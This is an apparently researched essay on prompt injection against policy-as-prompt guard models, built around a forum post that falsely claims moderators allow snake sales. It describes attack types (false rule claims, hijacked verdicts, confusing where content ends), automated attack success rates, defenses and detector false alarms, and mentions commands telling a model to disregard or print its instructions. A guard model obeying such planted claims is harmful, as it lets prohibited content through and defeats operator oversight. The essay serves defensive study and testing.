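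The team tried this on gpt-oss-20b, the parent of the smaller guard. They used the same training data and objective as Meta-SecAlign but adjusted only the gates, which have 18,432 parameters, compared with the 38 million that Meta-SecAlign adjusted. They then trained attacking models against several targets and tried each attacker on every version. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the original model, 85% against the Meta-SecAlign version and 10% against the version with gates. An attacker with access to the model's internal numbers could still get through but needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate.

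With ASIDE, the same model almost entirely lost the ability to call tools, even after Shilov and colleagues tried several ways of adapting it. A guard usually has no tools, so an operator could accept that loss. The model also did worse on tests that put worked examples before the question, which is more worrying because many policies contain examples of allowed and forbidden posts. On one such test, the original model scored 68.3%, the ASIDE version 52.1% and the version with gates 67.2%.

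The gates can make a model less likely to report planted instructions, which could matter for some guards. When asked to summarize emails and flag any planted instructions, the original model flagged 11.0% of the instructions and the version with gates flagged only 3.1%. If the forum bans posts that misstate its rules, its guard must detect the remark about the moderators to apply that ban. A minority of the gates increase attention to untrusted text. With only those gates switched on, the model flagged 28.2%, so ignoring a directive and detecting it may need different settings.

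### Inherent flaw or design choice

These results bear on a dispute about whether the lack of a boundary between instructions and data is inherent to language models or results only from how developers have built them so far.

Pant and colleagues make a mathematical case that the flaw is inherent in models of the current kind. Suppose someone has to decide whether a set of internal numbers came from trusted or untrusted text, and each is equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

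$$P_e^\star=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 if their distributions do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9, even the best method would be wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text enters the calculation of the output through attention, and that finite training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to encode the same content. They conclude that no defense inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

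The proof is more limited than its conclusion suggests. Policy and content are known to overlap in the embeddings, because the same word gets the same numbers in both, but Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap in later layers, where the model has used context. The theorem also concerns only a perfect guarantee, so it is compatible with an attack success rate of 50% or of one in a million.

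It also exempts several designs, including separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention with fixed barriers between them, and outside software that makes the final decision. Those exemptions support the view that the missing boundary is a design choice, but a guard can't take full advantage of them, because a barrier that kept the post from influencing the verdict would make the guard useless. Outside software could help if the model answered only narrow questions, such as whether the post offers an animal and names a price, and ordinary code then applied the ban. The remark couldn't amend the policy, because the policy wouldn't be in the prompt, but the post could still mislead the model about the facts. The operator would also lose some of the convenience of writing rules in plain language.

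Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make a stronger case that does not depend on how the model is built. They point out that an attack need not contain an instruction. An email asking for a travel refund might say that the head of department has approved it. An assistant should take this claim into account only if it is true. An assistant that cannot check will sometimes be wrong, whether it accepts such claims or rejects them. Labeling the email as data does not help, because the claim is already data.

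The evidence is mixed. One experiment tested Llama-3.3-70B on pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed authority or did not. The user had authorized only reading, but the model sent an email in 54.0% of cases with the claim and 49.8% without it, so the claim itself made little difference. An automated attacker that adapted the false context to its target succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks.

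The remark about the moderators is this kind of claim, so the argument applies to guards. But a guard has an advantage over an email assistant, because its policy can make the claim irrelevant. The forum's ban has no exception for sales that moderators have approved, so the guard can disregard the remark without finding out whether it is true, and without denying honest sellers anything the policy allows. An exception for approved sales would remove this advantage. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves accept that separating instructions from data is justified in simple uses, and a guard with one fixed policy is simpler than an assistant working through someone's inbox.

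The case that the missing boundary between policy and content is a design choice rests on experiments. Ordinary models are designed to give a word the same embedding in both, and Zverev and colleagues changed that without adding parameters. Shilov and colleagues cut the best attacker's success rate from 97% to 10% by training a tiny number of gates. These results make Schneier's hope that researchers would learn to separate control from data look more reasonable than it did in 2024. They also weaken David C's argument for the NCSC that a remedy has nothing to enforce in a model that only predicts tokens, because both designs enforce a label that the seller cannot change.

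Pant and colleagues compare the problem with computers that store programs and data in the same memory. This design let attackers disguise instructions as data, until chipmakers added a way to mark memory as non-executable. The comparison supports the view that designers can add a missing boundary later. But a processor will not run anything in memory marked that way, while a model with rotated embeddings or attention gates has only learned to give the marked text less influence, and nobody has proved a limit on how much influence remains.

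Leaving the label out of the model is therefore a design choice, and researchers have shown that they can add one. The theorem gives some reason to doubt that training alone will guarantee what the model does with that label. Neither team tested a guard model. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has open weights and the same basic design as the model that Shilov and colleagues modified, so someone could train the gates into it and measure its flip rate on the snake offers.

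## How guard models come to treat content as instructions

Developers train a policy-as-prompt guard to find and apply the rules in its prompt, including rules it has never seen before. A forum operator who bans the sale of live animals depends on this skill, because no vendor trained the guard on that ban. A seller can exploit the same skill by writing that the moderators are allowing sales this week, because that sentence has the form of a rule.

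### Learning to apply unfamiliar rules

*SafePyramid* (2026), a test set for guards of this kind, requires them to adapt to new policies in the prompt instead of relying on ideas about safety from their training. To teach DynaGuard to do this, for example, Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and then combined and reworded them to make policies. One rule forbids discounts, and another allows returns only for orders placed in the last 60 days. None of the rules in their test set appear in the training set, so a guard cannot do well by memorizing the training rules.

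Training on varied policies made a large difference. A small Qwen model trained on ordinary safety data had an F1 score of 33.3% on the test of business rules. The score was 75.4% when Hoover and colleagues applied the same training procedure to their own policies.

A model trained this way cannot recognize the operator's policy by its exact wording, because the wording keeps changing. It has to rely on where a sentence appears in the prompt and whether it sounds like a rule. In most training examples these two clues presumably agree. They conflict in the snake post, where the remark about the moderators sounds like a rule but appears in the content. Unless the training includes such conflicts, it does little to teach the model to give priority to a sentence's location.

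In some of Hoover and colleagues' conversations, users try to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules. The guard can learn from these that people sometimes misstate what is allowed. But those users are trying to persuade the chatbot, and the guard only has to notice whether they succeeded. The seller's remark is aimed at the forum's moderator, which here is the guard itself.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes much the same point as Schneier, that responding to input is also what makes a model useful. A guard's developers therefore have to train it to follow a rule in one part of the prompt but not when the same words appear in another.

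It is unclear how well guards learn even the first half of this. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" just 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half its size, did so 64% of the time, or 82% if it reasoned first. With the whole policy deleted, all three setups mostly defaulted to "safe". DynaGuard therefore usually needs a policy to flag a conversation, but it often seems to flag one for a reason other than the rule it breaks.

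The seller's remark is also an attempt to delete a rule. If a guard often ignores rule deletions made by the operator, it may resist the seller's attempt only because it tends to ignore deletions.

The guards that respond best to changes in policy may also be the easiest to mislead, but nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the available evidence is mixed. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which accepts any written policy, did well in Zhou and colleagues' test but did worse than its parent model in OpenAI's tests of the instruction hierarchy.

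### Four errors on the forum

A guard on the pet owners' forum can treat content as instructions in four ways. In the table, *R*(*P*, *c*) is again the verdict a careful person would reach by applying policy *P* to content *c*.

| Error | On the forum | What the guard returns |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the content | A member asks how to feed a snake, and the guard explains how | Text that is not a verdict |
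| Adopting a rule from the content | The seller says the moderators are allowing sales this week, and the guard applies this exception | *R*(*P*′, *c*), the right verdict under a changed policy |
| Giving a requested verdict | The seller asks for the post to be approved, and the guard approves it | The label the seller wanted |
| Mistaking where the content ends | The seller's signature, a line about snake care, appears below the offer, and the guard judges only the signature | *R*(*P*, *c*′), the right verdict on different text |

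When the guard adopts the seller's rule, it may reason soundly but from the wrong policy. When it gives a requested verdict, it doesn't apply any policy. If it misjudges the boundary between policy and post, it applies the right policy to the wrong text. It can also mistake the end of the post for the operator's text, so that any claim about the rules there looks like part of the policy.

The last three errors all produce "does not violate" on the snake offer, so a tester who sees only the verdict cannot tell them apart, but small changes to the post can help. If the remark allows only snake sales and the seller offers a parrot, a guard that had adopted the remark as a rule should still flag the post, while a guard that was giving the seller the desired verdict might pass it. To check for a boundary error, the tester can put a second obvious violation in the signature. A guard that judges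 only the signature will now flag the post.

The errors have different remedies, so it helps to know which one occurred. For example, special tokens can help a guard model identify where a post ends, but they do not stop it from treating the post's claims about the rules as true.

### What a fixed list of answers prevents

Developers often restrict a guard's output to a few labels, some more strictly than others. When Suleymanov and colleagues tested a guard called x-Guard, their system prompt told it not to answer the user and to put its label inside tags. A model can fail to follow such instructions. Hoover and colleagues instead start DynaGuard's output with a tag that introduces an answer, so the model is likely to continue with a label.

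The strictest method is to ignore everything except the permitted labels. The software looks up the probability that the model gives each label and returns the more likely one:

$$G(P,c)=\underset{v\,\in\,\{\text{violates, does not violate}\}}{\arg\max}\;P_\theta\big(v\mid T(P,c)\big)$$

Here *T*(*P*, *c*) is the single text that contains both the policy and the post. A guard that works this way cannot return advice about feeding snakes, because advice is not on the list of permitted labels. It can still make the other three errors, since each ends in a permitted label. The restriction applies only after the model has processed the whole prompt, so the remark about the moderators may already have affected the probabilities.

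The restriction can also hide the first error. Suppose a member asks how to feed a snake, and the model is about to answer the question instead of judging the post. In this invented example, it gives a probability of 90% to words that would begin the advice, 6% to "does not violate" and 4% to "violates". Software that compares only the two labels returns "does not violate", apparently with 60% confidence. That verdict is correct, but the same error could produce the same label for a post that broke the rules.

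An operator with access to the probabilities can catch this by adding up those of the permitted labels. In the example, they total only 10%, so the software could send the post to a moderator.

### Guards that answered instead of judging

Young (November 2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found the first error in two guard models. Young tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. (Young's listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, so at least one of the counts is wrong.) The guards could write freely, and a program then searched each response for a verdict.

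NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B gave a substantive reply instead of a verdict in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. If these percentages are of all 1,445 prompts, that is about 197 and 160 replies. Young's examples of these replies include disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people, which a guard model is supposed to stop.

The two rates are less precise than they look. A program identified the replies by searching for long, conversational responses, and Young checked only a sample of them by hand. The guards could write at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so even Young's "complete" articles must have been short. About a third of the prompts were harmless, and a guard that answers one of them makes the same error without producing anything dangerous. Young does not say how many of the counted replies were harmful.

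The cause is also uncertain. Young suggests that these guards started out as general-purpose assistants and that their later safety training was too weak to suppress the tendency to answer requests. This is plausible, since a chatbot's training rewards it for answering questions, but Young did not test it, for example by comparing two guards that differed only in the model they were built from. Many of the prompts were jailbreaks, which are written to get a model to break its rules, often by giving it a character to play. Young reports only one rate for each guard, so we can't tell how often a plain question was enough to produce a reply.

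The prompt template around the content may have contributed. Young tested five of the guards with seven templates. The program could not read a verdict in 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one percentage point. Operators who write a new template should therefore check that the guard still returns readable verdicts.

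Substantive replies may be only part of the problem. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts, and Young reports that it allowed 12.5% of them. If both figures cover the same prompts, the remaining 37.6% got no usable verdict, a much larger share than the 11.1% of responses that Young counted as substantive replies.

Whether this matters to the forum depends on its software. If the software holds back any post without a readable verdict, a guard that answers questions creates work for the moderators but lets nothing through. It is riskier if the software searches the output for keywords. As a last resort, Young's program looked for words that suggested refusal or permission. If the guard explained that a food was safe for snakes, such a program might treat "safe" as the verdict.

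Training can also make a guard too prone to judge whatever it receives. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes an image guard, QwenGuard, that answered a user's simple multiple-choice question with its usual long safety assessment. The paper counts this as a failure to follow instructions. On the forum, assessing a user's question would be better than answering it, as long as the guard still followed the operator's instructions.

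### Attack rates on five guards

Young's study was mostly about whether guards recognize harmful prompts. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often added text could reverse a guard's correct verdict. They collected more than 150 safety policies from fields such as finance, law and social media, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models write examples that broke the rules and others that complied.

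To make the attacks, the researchers began with three kinds of added text:

- **Shifting the risk categories.** The text pretends that the list of risks has changed. This is the closest of the three to the remark about the moderators.
- **Distracting the model's reasoning.** The text adds an unrelated problem for the model to work on.
- **Hijacking the instructions.** The text tries to dictate the model's output.

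Two automated methods, PAIR and AutoDAN, then revised these texts repeatedly, using a model's responses to make them more effective. The finished text went at the end of the unsafe example.

The team tested the attacks on what it considered the five most advanced of the 19 guards in the study. It kept only the unsafe examples that all five had flagged before anything was added. The attack success rate is the share of these examples that a guard passed as safe after the attack was added.

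| Guard | Average attack success rate | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 3.6% (finance) | 35.6% (EU data protection law) |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 64.5% | 33.2% (finance) | 99.1% (EU data protection law) |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% | 42.0% (finance) | 89.2% (education) |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% | 52.9% (law) | 97.0% (code) |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 92.8% | 67.4% (EU AI Act) | 99.7% (education) |

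Filtering the examples makes the comparison between guards fairer, because every guard starts with a perfect score on the same set. But it also excludes the unsafe examples that a guard misses without any attack. WildGuard missed 22.9% of all unsafe finance examples this way, while attacks caused it to miss 3.6% of the filtered examples. An operator in finance might therefore gain more from improving WildGuard's ordinary accuracy than from protecting it against these attacks.

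Because the filter left only examples that every guard had flagged, any change in a verdict had to favor the attacker. A guard whose verdicts sometimes change at random would therefore appear somewhat vulnerable to attack even if the added text had no effect.

The guards resisted attacks better when the harm was more serious. The attack success rate against WildGuard was close to zero for practices that the EU AI Act prohibits, and noticeably higher for risks that the act regulates less strictly. Kang and colleagues suggest that the verdict is harder to change in serious cases because their meaning is clearer. If so, the forum's guard should be easier to mislead about a "rehoming fee" than about an animal offered at a stated price.

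### Why these rates do not isolate the shared channel

Granite Guardian's alarming 92.8% does not show how often a guard mistakes content for policy, because PAIR and AutoDAN keep any change that makes an attack work better, whether or not the result still reads like a rule or an order. A passage that began as a false claim about the risk categories may work because its tone or topic resembles harmless text from the guard's training, a weakness that a classifier with no policy in its prompt can also have.

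The results also combine the three kinds of attack. If a guard has an average attack success rate of 60%, with equal numbers of each kind, it may have let through 60% of every kind, in which case it has a general weakness to added text. Or it may have let through 90% of the attacks that shifted the risk categories and 45% of each of the others. In that case it has a particular problem with false rules, which its developers should work on first.

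A comparison with neutral text of the same length would help, as would a comparison between two versions of the same model, one given the policy in its prompt and the other trained on it. If the attacks worked equally well on both versions, the shared channel would probably not explain most of the successes.

Later work has begun to distinguish between guards following instructions in the content and guards mistaking which text they should judge. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) found that instructions alone reversed at most 7.0% of correct verdicts on four guards and 20.2% on a fifth. Attacks that confused a guard about which text it was judging were far more successful, even with the policy in the system message. A guard that ignores instructions in a post may therefore still fail because it judges the wrong text, and an operator who tests only whether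 it follows instructions will miss this weakness.

### Verdicts that change without an order

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studies whether harmless extra text changes a guard's verdict. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The guard may then receive the documents along with the question, although they do not make the question any more or less harmful.

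They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, along with the general-purpose models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Each model's prompt listed the same 16 unsafe categories. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions and had each guard judge every question twice, once alone and once with five related passages from Wikipedia. They also tested the models as output guards on about 54,000 chatbot responses. In that test, they added the passages only to the accompanying question and left the response unchanged.

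| | Input guards | Output guards |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of verdicts that changed | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of changes that were for the worse | 72% | 64% |

The researchers identified changes for the worse differently for input and output guards. Every question in the input test was harmful, so they could count every change from "unsafe" to "safe" as an error. They had no correct answers for the output guards, so they labeled 150 changed verdicts by hand, 30 for each guard. The share that got worse ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, though these shares are rough because each is based on only 30 verdicts.

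The passages mostly pushed the verdicts toward "safe". When She and colleagues repeated the input test with 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only 33% of those changes made the verdict wrong, and the rest corrected false alarms. The researchers suggest that guards may associate encyclopedic writing with harmless content. On the forum, a paragraph about the natural history of snakes might make an offer to sell a snake look more like an educational post, even though the paragraph contains nothing about the rules.

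The added text did contain an instruction, however. The Wikipedia passages had none, but the researchers joined them to the question with a standard chatbot template, which tells the chatbot to answer using only its own knowledge and the documents. The guard received this instruction whenever it received the passages, and never when it judged the question alone.

Most of the changes appeared with the first passage, and adding up to nine more made little difference for most guards. She and colleagues reasonably infer that the length of the text is not the main cause. But the template's instruction also arrives with the first passage and stays the same after that, so the same pattern would appear if the template were responsible. A run with the template and no passages would have shown whether the template alone causes the changes, but the study reports no such run.

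The passages themselves had some effect. As their number rose from one to ten, the share of Llama Guard 4's verdict changes that were for the worse rose from 55.1% to 94.7%, although the template stayed the same. Replacing the related passages with random ones made Llama Guard 3 and the gpt-oss models more consistent as input guards but made Llama Guard 4 less so. The study is therefore good evidence that added text can change a verdict even when it contains no instructions, but weaker evidence of how much of the 10.9% came from such text.

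Revising the prompt to tell the guards to ignore the passages helped only a little. It made all five output guards and three of the five input guards more consistent, but for four of the input guards, a larger share of the remaining verdict changes were for the worse. Making gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its rate of changed verdicts by about half a percentage point as an input guard and 1.5 points as an output guard. The smaller model often used up its token limit while reasoning and returned no verdict about 20% of the time.

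These results are a reason to include a control, such as the sentence about moving house, in the paired test of verdicts. If the control sentence flips 5% of the guard's verdicts and the remark about the moderators flips 8%, the remark's claim about the rules accounts for only about three of those eight percentage points.

### Moving a rule without rewording it

The cleanest test of the shared channel would move text within the prompt without changing its wording. The remark about the moderators could appear in the policy in one version and in the post in another. The tester could also move the whole policy from the system message to the user message and leave the post unchanged. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test of a policy-as-prompt guard.

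Li and colleagues come closest to testing how placement affects a guard. In their test of the decision model Jev, they move a sentence from the content into the instruction field, which only the developer can write to. Jev is designed to take the content and the questions about it as separate inputs, so their result may not apply to a guard with an ordinary prompt. The SEP dataset also varies placement, but it does not test guards.

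*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the placement of rules on another task, asking five general-purpose models to write essays under a long list of rules. The same list went either in the system message or at the start of the user message. With the rules in the user message, Claude Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of them and a Qwen model 5.1 points more. Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer and another Qwen model 1.8 points fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

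Placement therefore matters, but neither position was better for every model. Putting the ban on sales in the system message won't necessarily make a guard apply it more reliably. The essays also contained no text from a stranger trying to change the rules, so the experiment didn't test which placement protects better against such text.

A placement test on a guard would also have to account for its sensitivity to other details of the prompt. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the prompt around the content. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of harmless items with the original prompt and 49% when the researchers reworded the policy. Just swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" brought this down to 33%. On another benchmark, the same swap raised the share of violations that Gemma-2-9B missed from 6% to 46%.

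Overall accuracy can conceal such changes. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that a new prompt format may alter decisions on particular posts while the average score stays the same. When Li, Zhao and Xiao shuffled the order of the rules, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B with reasoning barely changed (77.7%, compared with 77.3% before), but its verdicts on individual items were only 89% consistent. A tester who moves a rule should therefore compare the verdicts on each post, not just overall accuracy.

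Moving the remark from the post to the policy usually gives the words a different role and also puts them earlier in the prompt. Either change could affect the verdict. To separate the two effects, the tester could run the experiment with the policy before the post and again with the order reversed. If the guard accepts the exception only when it appears in the policy, in both orders, then it is responding to the role of the words and not merely their position. Some guards, such as Granite Guardian, already take the content first. For others the reversed layout would be unfamiliar, so the tester should first check that they still classify ordinary posts as accurately with it.

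## Content that quotes a command without giving one

A quotation can change who is speaking within a single post, just as moving the seller's remark from the post to the policy does. Suppose a forum member writes, "A seller told me the moderators are allowing sales this week. Is that true?" The post contains the seller's whole remark, but the member is only asking about it. A guard makes an error if it flags this question or if it treats the seller's claim as true.

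### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Snakes eat mice" uses the word "snakes" to talk about animals, while "'Snakes' has six letters" mentions the word itself. Reporting what someone else said is also a mention. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, trace the discussion back to the logicians Tarski and Quine. They add that people often leave out quotation marks online, so a reader has to recognize a mention from context.

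CERT.at gives several examples of words whose meaning depends on context. An actor slips a wedding vow into a colleague's copy of the script, and the colleague says it on set. The vow is not in the official script, so it is unclear whether the colleague has made a real promise. Someone dictating the manual for a dictation program has to say "delete last word" without the program deleting a word. In the example closest to a guard model's work, a chief executive forwards a phishing email to a secretary with the note "please handle this", wanting the secretary to check whether the email is genuine. The secretary takes the note as a request to do what the email demands.

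A guard's wrapper presents the whole post as something to judge, as if it were in quotation marks, so the guard should obey nothing in it. But the seller is using the words in it to tell people that sales are allowed. The guard also has to determine what the author is doing with the words, because the ban covers offering two snakes but not reporting someone else's offer.

A guard may follow the seller's instruction and approve the offer if it fails to detect the outer quotation marks, or flag the member who reported the seller if it misses a quotation within the post. An operator who tries to prevent the first mistake can easily cause more of the second.

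### A clause against directives

The obvious remedy is to add a policy clause against posts that tell the moderator how to judge them or claim that the rules have changed. Under this clause, the remark about the moderators counts against the snake post.

There is a good case for this clause, because people on a pet forum write to other members and seldom have reason to address the moderator's software. It takes a minute to add, and if the guard reports which rule a post broke, the operator also gets a record of attempts to mislead the guard.

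Groq's sample policy for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b consists entirely of rules of this kind. It requires a category and a short reason along with the verdict. In Groq's one test case, the content is a blunt command to disregard the model's instructions, and the model correctly flags it as a "Direct Override".

That case is easy, though, because the command begins in nearly the same words as the policy's first sample violation. The policy's two safe examples are also easy. One is a question about the model's limitations and the other is a request for a Python script, so the policy has no example of a harmless post that quotes a command.

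The posts below are all harmless, and a guard could mistake any of them for a violation of the clause.

| Post | What might trigger the clause |
|---|---|
| A lesson on how sellers try to fool moderation software | It quotes directives that sellers wrote for a guard |
| A report of a suspicious message | It repeats the remark that the moderators are allowing sales this week |
| A reminder of the forum's rules | It states a rule, perhaps not quite in the operator's words |
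| An appeal to the moderators | It asks them to restore a post about feeding snakes |
| A recipe for parrot food | It is full of imperatives, including one to disregard the instructions on the packet |

The recipe should be the easiest, since its commands are for a cook and the clause covers only directives aimed at the moderator.

The lesson and the report are harder cases because they repeat directives that someone did aim at a moderator. The operator can exempt quoted directives, but a seller might then present the whole snake advertisement as a quotation from a friend. The exemption should therefore cover only the directive, because an offer with a price and contact details still advertises the snakes, whoever wrote it.

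A member who misremembers the rules makes a false claim about them, as the seller did. The guard can compare the claim with the policy, but it cannot tell an honest mistake from a lie. The operator has to decide whether the clause should cover both.

The distinction between use and mention does not help with the appeal, because the member is using the words to ask for a different verdict. The appeal differs from the seller's case because members are entitled to appeal. The forum could take appeals through a separate form that goes to a person, so that honest members would rarely need to address the guard.

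*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes a benchmark that includes quotation among its test categories. Its labels record whether there is a quotation, whose words it repeats, whether the model may reproduce them, and whether the task is to classify, translate or carry out those words. Similar labels would help a tester write reference verdicts for the posts in the table.

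### The same model enforces the clause

The clause is partly circular, because the guard enforces it by processing the same input that contains the directive. If the guard can recognize the remark as the seller's claim and disregard it, the guard should flag the offer even without the clause. If the remark has already distorted how the guard applies the ban, it may also distort how the guard applies the clause.

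This objection would be decisive if a directive either had no effect on a guard or took it over completely. But resistance is a matter of degree. Let *F* be the flip rate on the snake offers without the clause, and *m* the share of those flipped offers that still pass once the policy includes it. If the clause causes no new errors on these offers, the flip rate becomes

$$F_{\text{clause}}=mF.$$

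If the original flip rate were 10% and *m* were 0.6 (both invented figures), the new rate would be 6%. The circularity is a reason to expect *m* to be fairly high, but not to expect it to be 1.

The clause's value should depend on which of the four errors the guard makes. A guard that adopts the seller's rule drops the ban on sales but keeps the clause, which the post still violates. If the guard instead returns the verdict the seller wants, the clause makes no difference. A seller who guesses that the clause exists can also claim that the moderators have suspended it. The clause therefore works best against people who have not thought about it, probably including most snake sellers.

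Recognizing a directive and resisting it can be separate abilities, which the objection also overlooks. Shilov and colleagues' attention gates made gpt-oss-20b better at ignoring planted instructions but worse at reporting them. Some guards might do the reverse, detecting a directive if the policy requires them to check for one but following it otherwise.

The operator can reduce the circularity by having something other than the guard enforce the clause, such as a classifier trained to detect prompt injection, which has no policy to amend. The classifier will still miss some attacks, as the NCSC warns of any such product, and will raise false alarms, which researchers have measured in some detail.

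### False alarms on suspicious words

Li and Liu (2024) introduced NotInject in *InjecGuard*. It is a set of 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". They found the words by comparing attacks with ordinary prompts, had GPT-4o-mini write sentences with one, two or three of them, and checked the results by hand. They used other datasets to measure the share of attacks caught.

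| Detector | Harmless NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

PromptGuard flagged nearly every harmless sentence, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless text. Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms but missed most of the attacks. GPT-4o most resembles a guard whose policy has a clause against directives, because Li and Liu prompted it to decide whether each text was an injection.

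The researchers trained their own classifier, InjecGuard, and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can hardly be an attack, so any token it flagged indicated a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught did not drop.

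These figures are two years old, and many newer guards do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) tested eight general safety guards on it. Granite Guardian had the most false alarms, flagging 1.8% of sentences with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the sentences with one or two such words and 2.7% of those with three. But these guards were checking for harmful content in general, so their low rates do not show how they would apply a specific rule against directives. NotInject is also easier than the report of the seller's message, because it tests suspicious words rather than quoted commands.

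### False alarms on text about attacks

Error rates are much higher on text that discusses attacks. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) describes a test on 2,386 harmless security documents, including white papers and training material that quote or discuss attacks. A simple classifier based on short strings of characters flagged 51.9% of them. Prompt Guard 2, a small language model from Meta, flagged 21.3%. The paper concludes that the larger model reduces the problem of distinguishing use from mention but does not solve it.

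In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 harmless prompts about security, instructions and related topics from public datasets. They also wrote 600 that were meant to be especially difficult, including security lessons, discussions of policy and harmless imperatives. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 98.8% on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31.4% of the public prompts and 48.1% of the ones they wrote. Adjusting the threshold could not fix this, because in one training run the classifier gave 32.1% of all the harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9.

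A fixed list of suspicious keyword patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data but flagged 22.9% of the difficult harmless prompts. A classifier based on word frequencies assigned a 72% probability of attack to a question about why a quoted command is risky in a legal research tool. It assigned 85% to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks, even though that request quotes no command.

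A pet forum would have few posts like these, so its false alarm rate should be lower. But even a low rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim's best classifier flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. They calculate that if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, 7% of its alarms would be correct. A forum that blocked every flagged post would mostly block innocent members. It makes more sense to send a post to a moderator if the clause is the only rule it seems to break.

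Ordinary instructions can also cause false alarms, so the parrot recipe is a realistic test case. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combination of defenses raised false alarms on 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation.

The format of a text also affects whether a detector flags it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of harmless outputs from software tools in two agent benchmarks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of the outputs in both benchmarks. Since a detector may perform differently on different kinds of text, the forum's operator should test the detector on the forum's own posts.

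### Teaching the difference

Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts to the training data, in much the same style as the difficult prompts specially written for their tests. False alarms on those test prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the public ones they fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. The classifier seems to have learned to recognize that style rather than what makes a prompt harmless.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, had better results with matched examples. They trained probes to detect attacks from a model's internal activations, and added to the training data the same conversations without the attack and harmless text formatted like an attack. Across six open models, false alarms on the harmless look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%, and the probes caught a median 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.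 These results are for applications seen in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low but detection varied.

Matching examples probably helps because a classifier cannot use topic or length to separate a pair that differs only in whether someone is giving a command.

Language models can also learn from a prompt to distinguish mentioning a statement from using it. Gligorić and colleagues tested models on counterspeech, which repeats hateful or false claims in order to dispute them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. When it misread the mention, it wrongly classified 15.8% of the replies as hate speech or misinformation, compared with 4.5% when it read the mention correctly. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. GPT-4 is an old model, but any operator can easily try adding such an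 explanation.

### Commands quoted inside the policy

The forum's operator could follow this advice by adding the snake post to the policy as an example of a violation and the member's question about the seller's remark as an example of a permitted post. Together they would show that the same words can be a violation in one post and harmless in another. But the policy would then contain the remark about the moderators twice, both times as part of a sample post and not as a rule.

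*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* points out that safety prompts often quote commands without giving them, because they include examples of the text they prohibit. Two of the four examples in Groq's policy quote attempts to manipulate a model. One tells the model to disregard its instructions, and the other tells it to print them. Both examples are in the system message, so the guard has to follow the rules there without following the commands quoted beside them.

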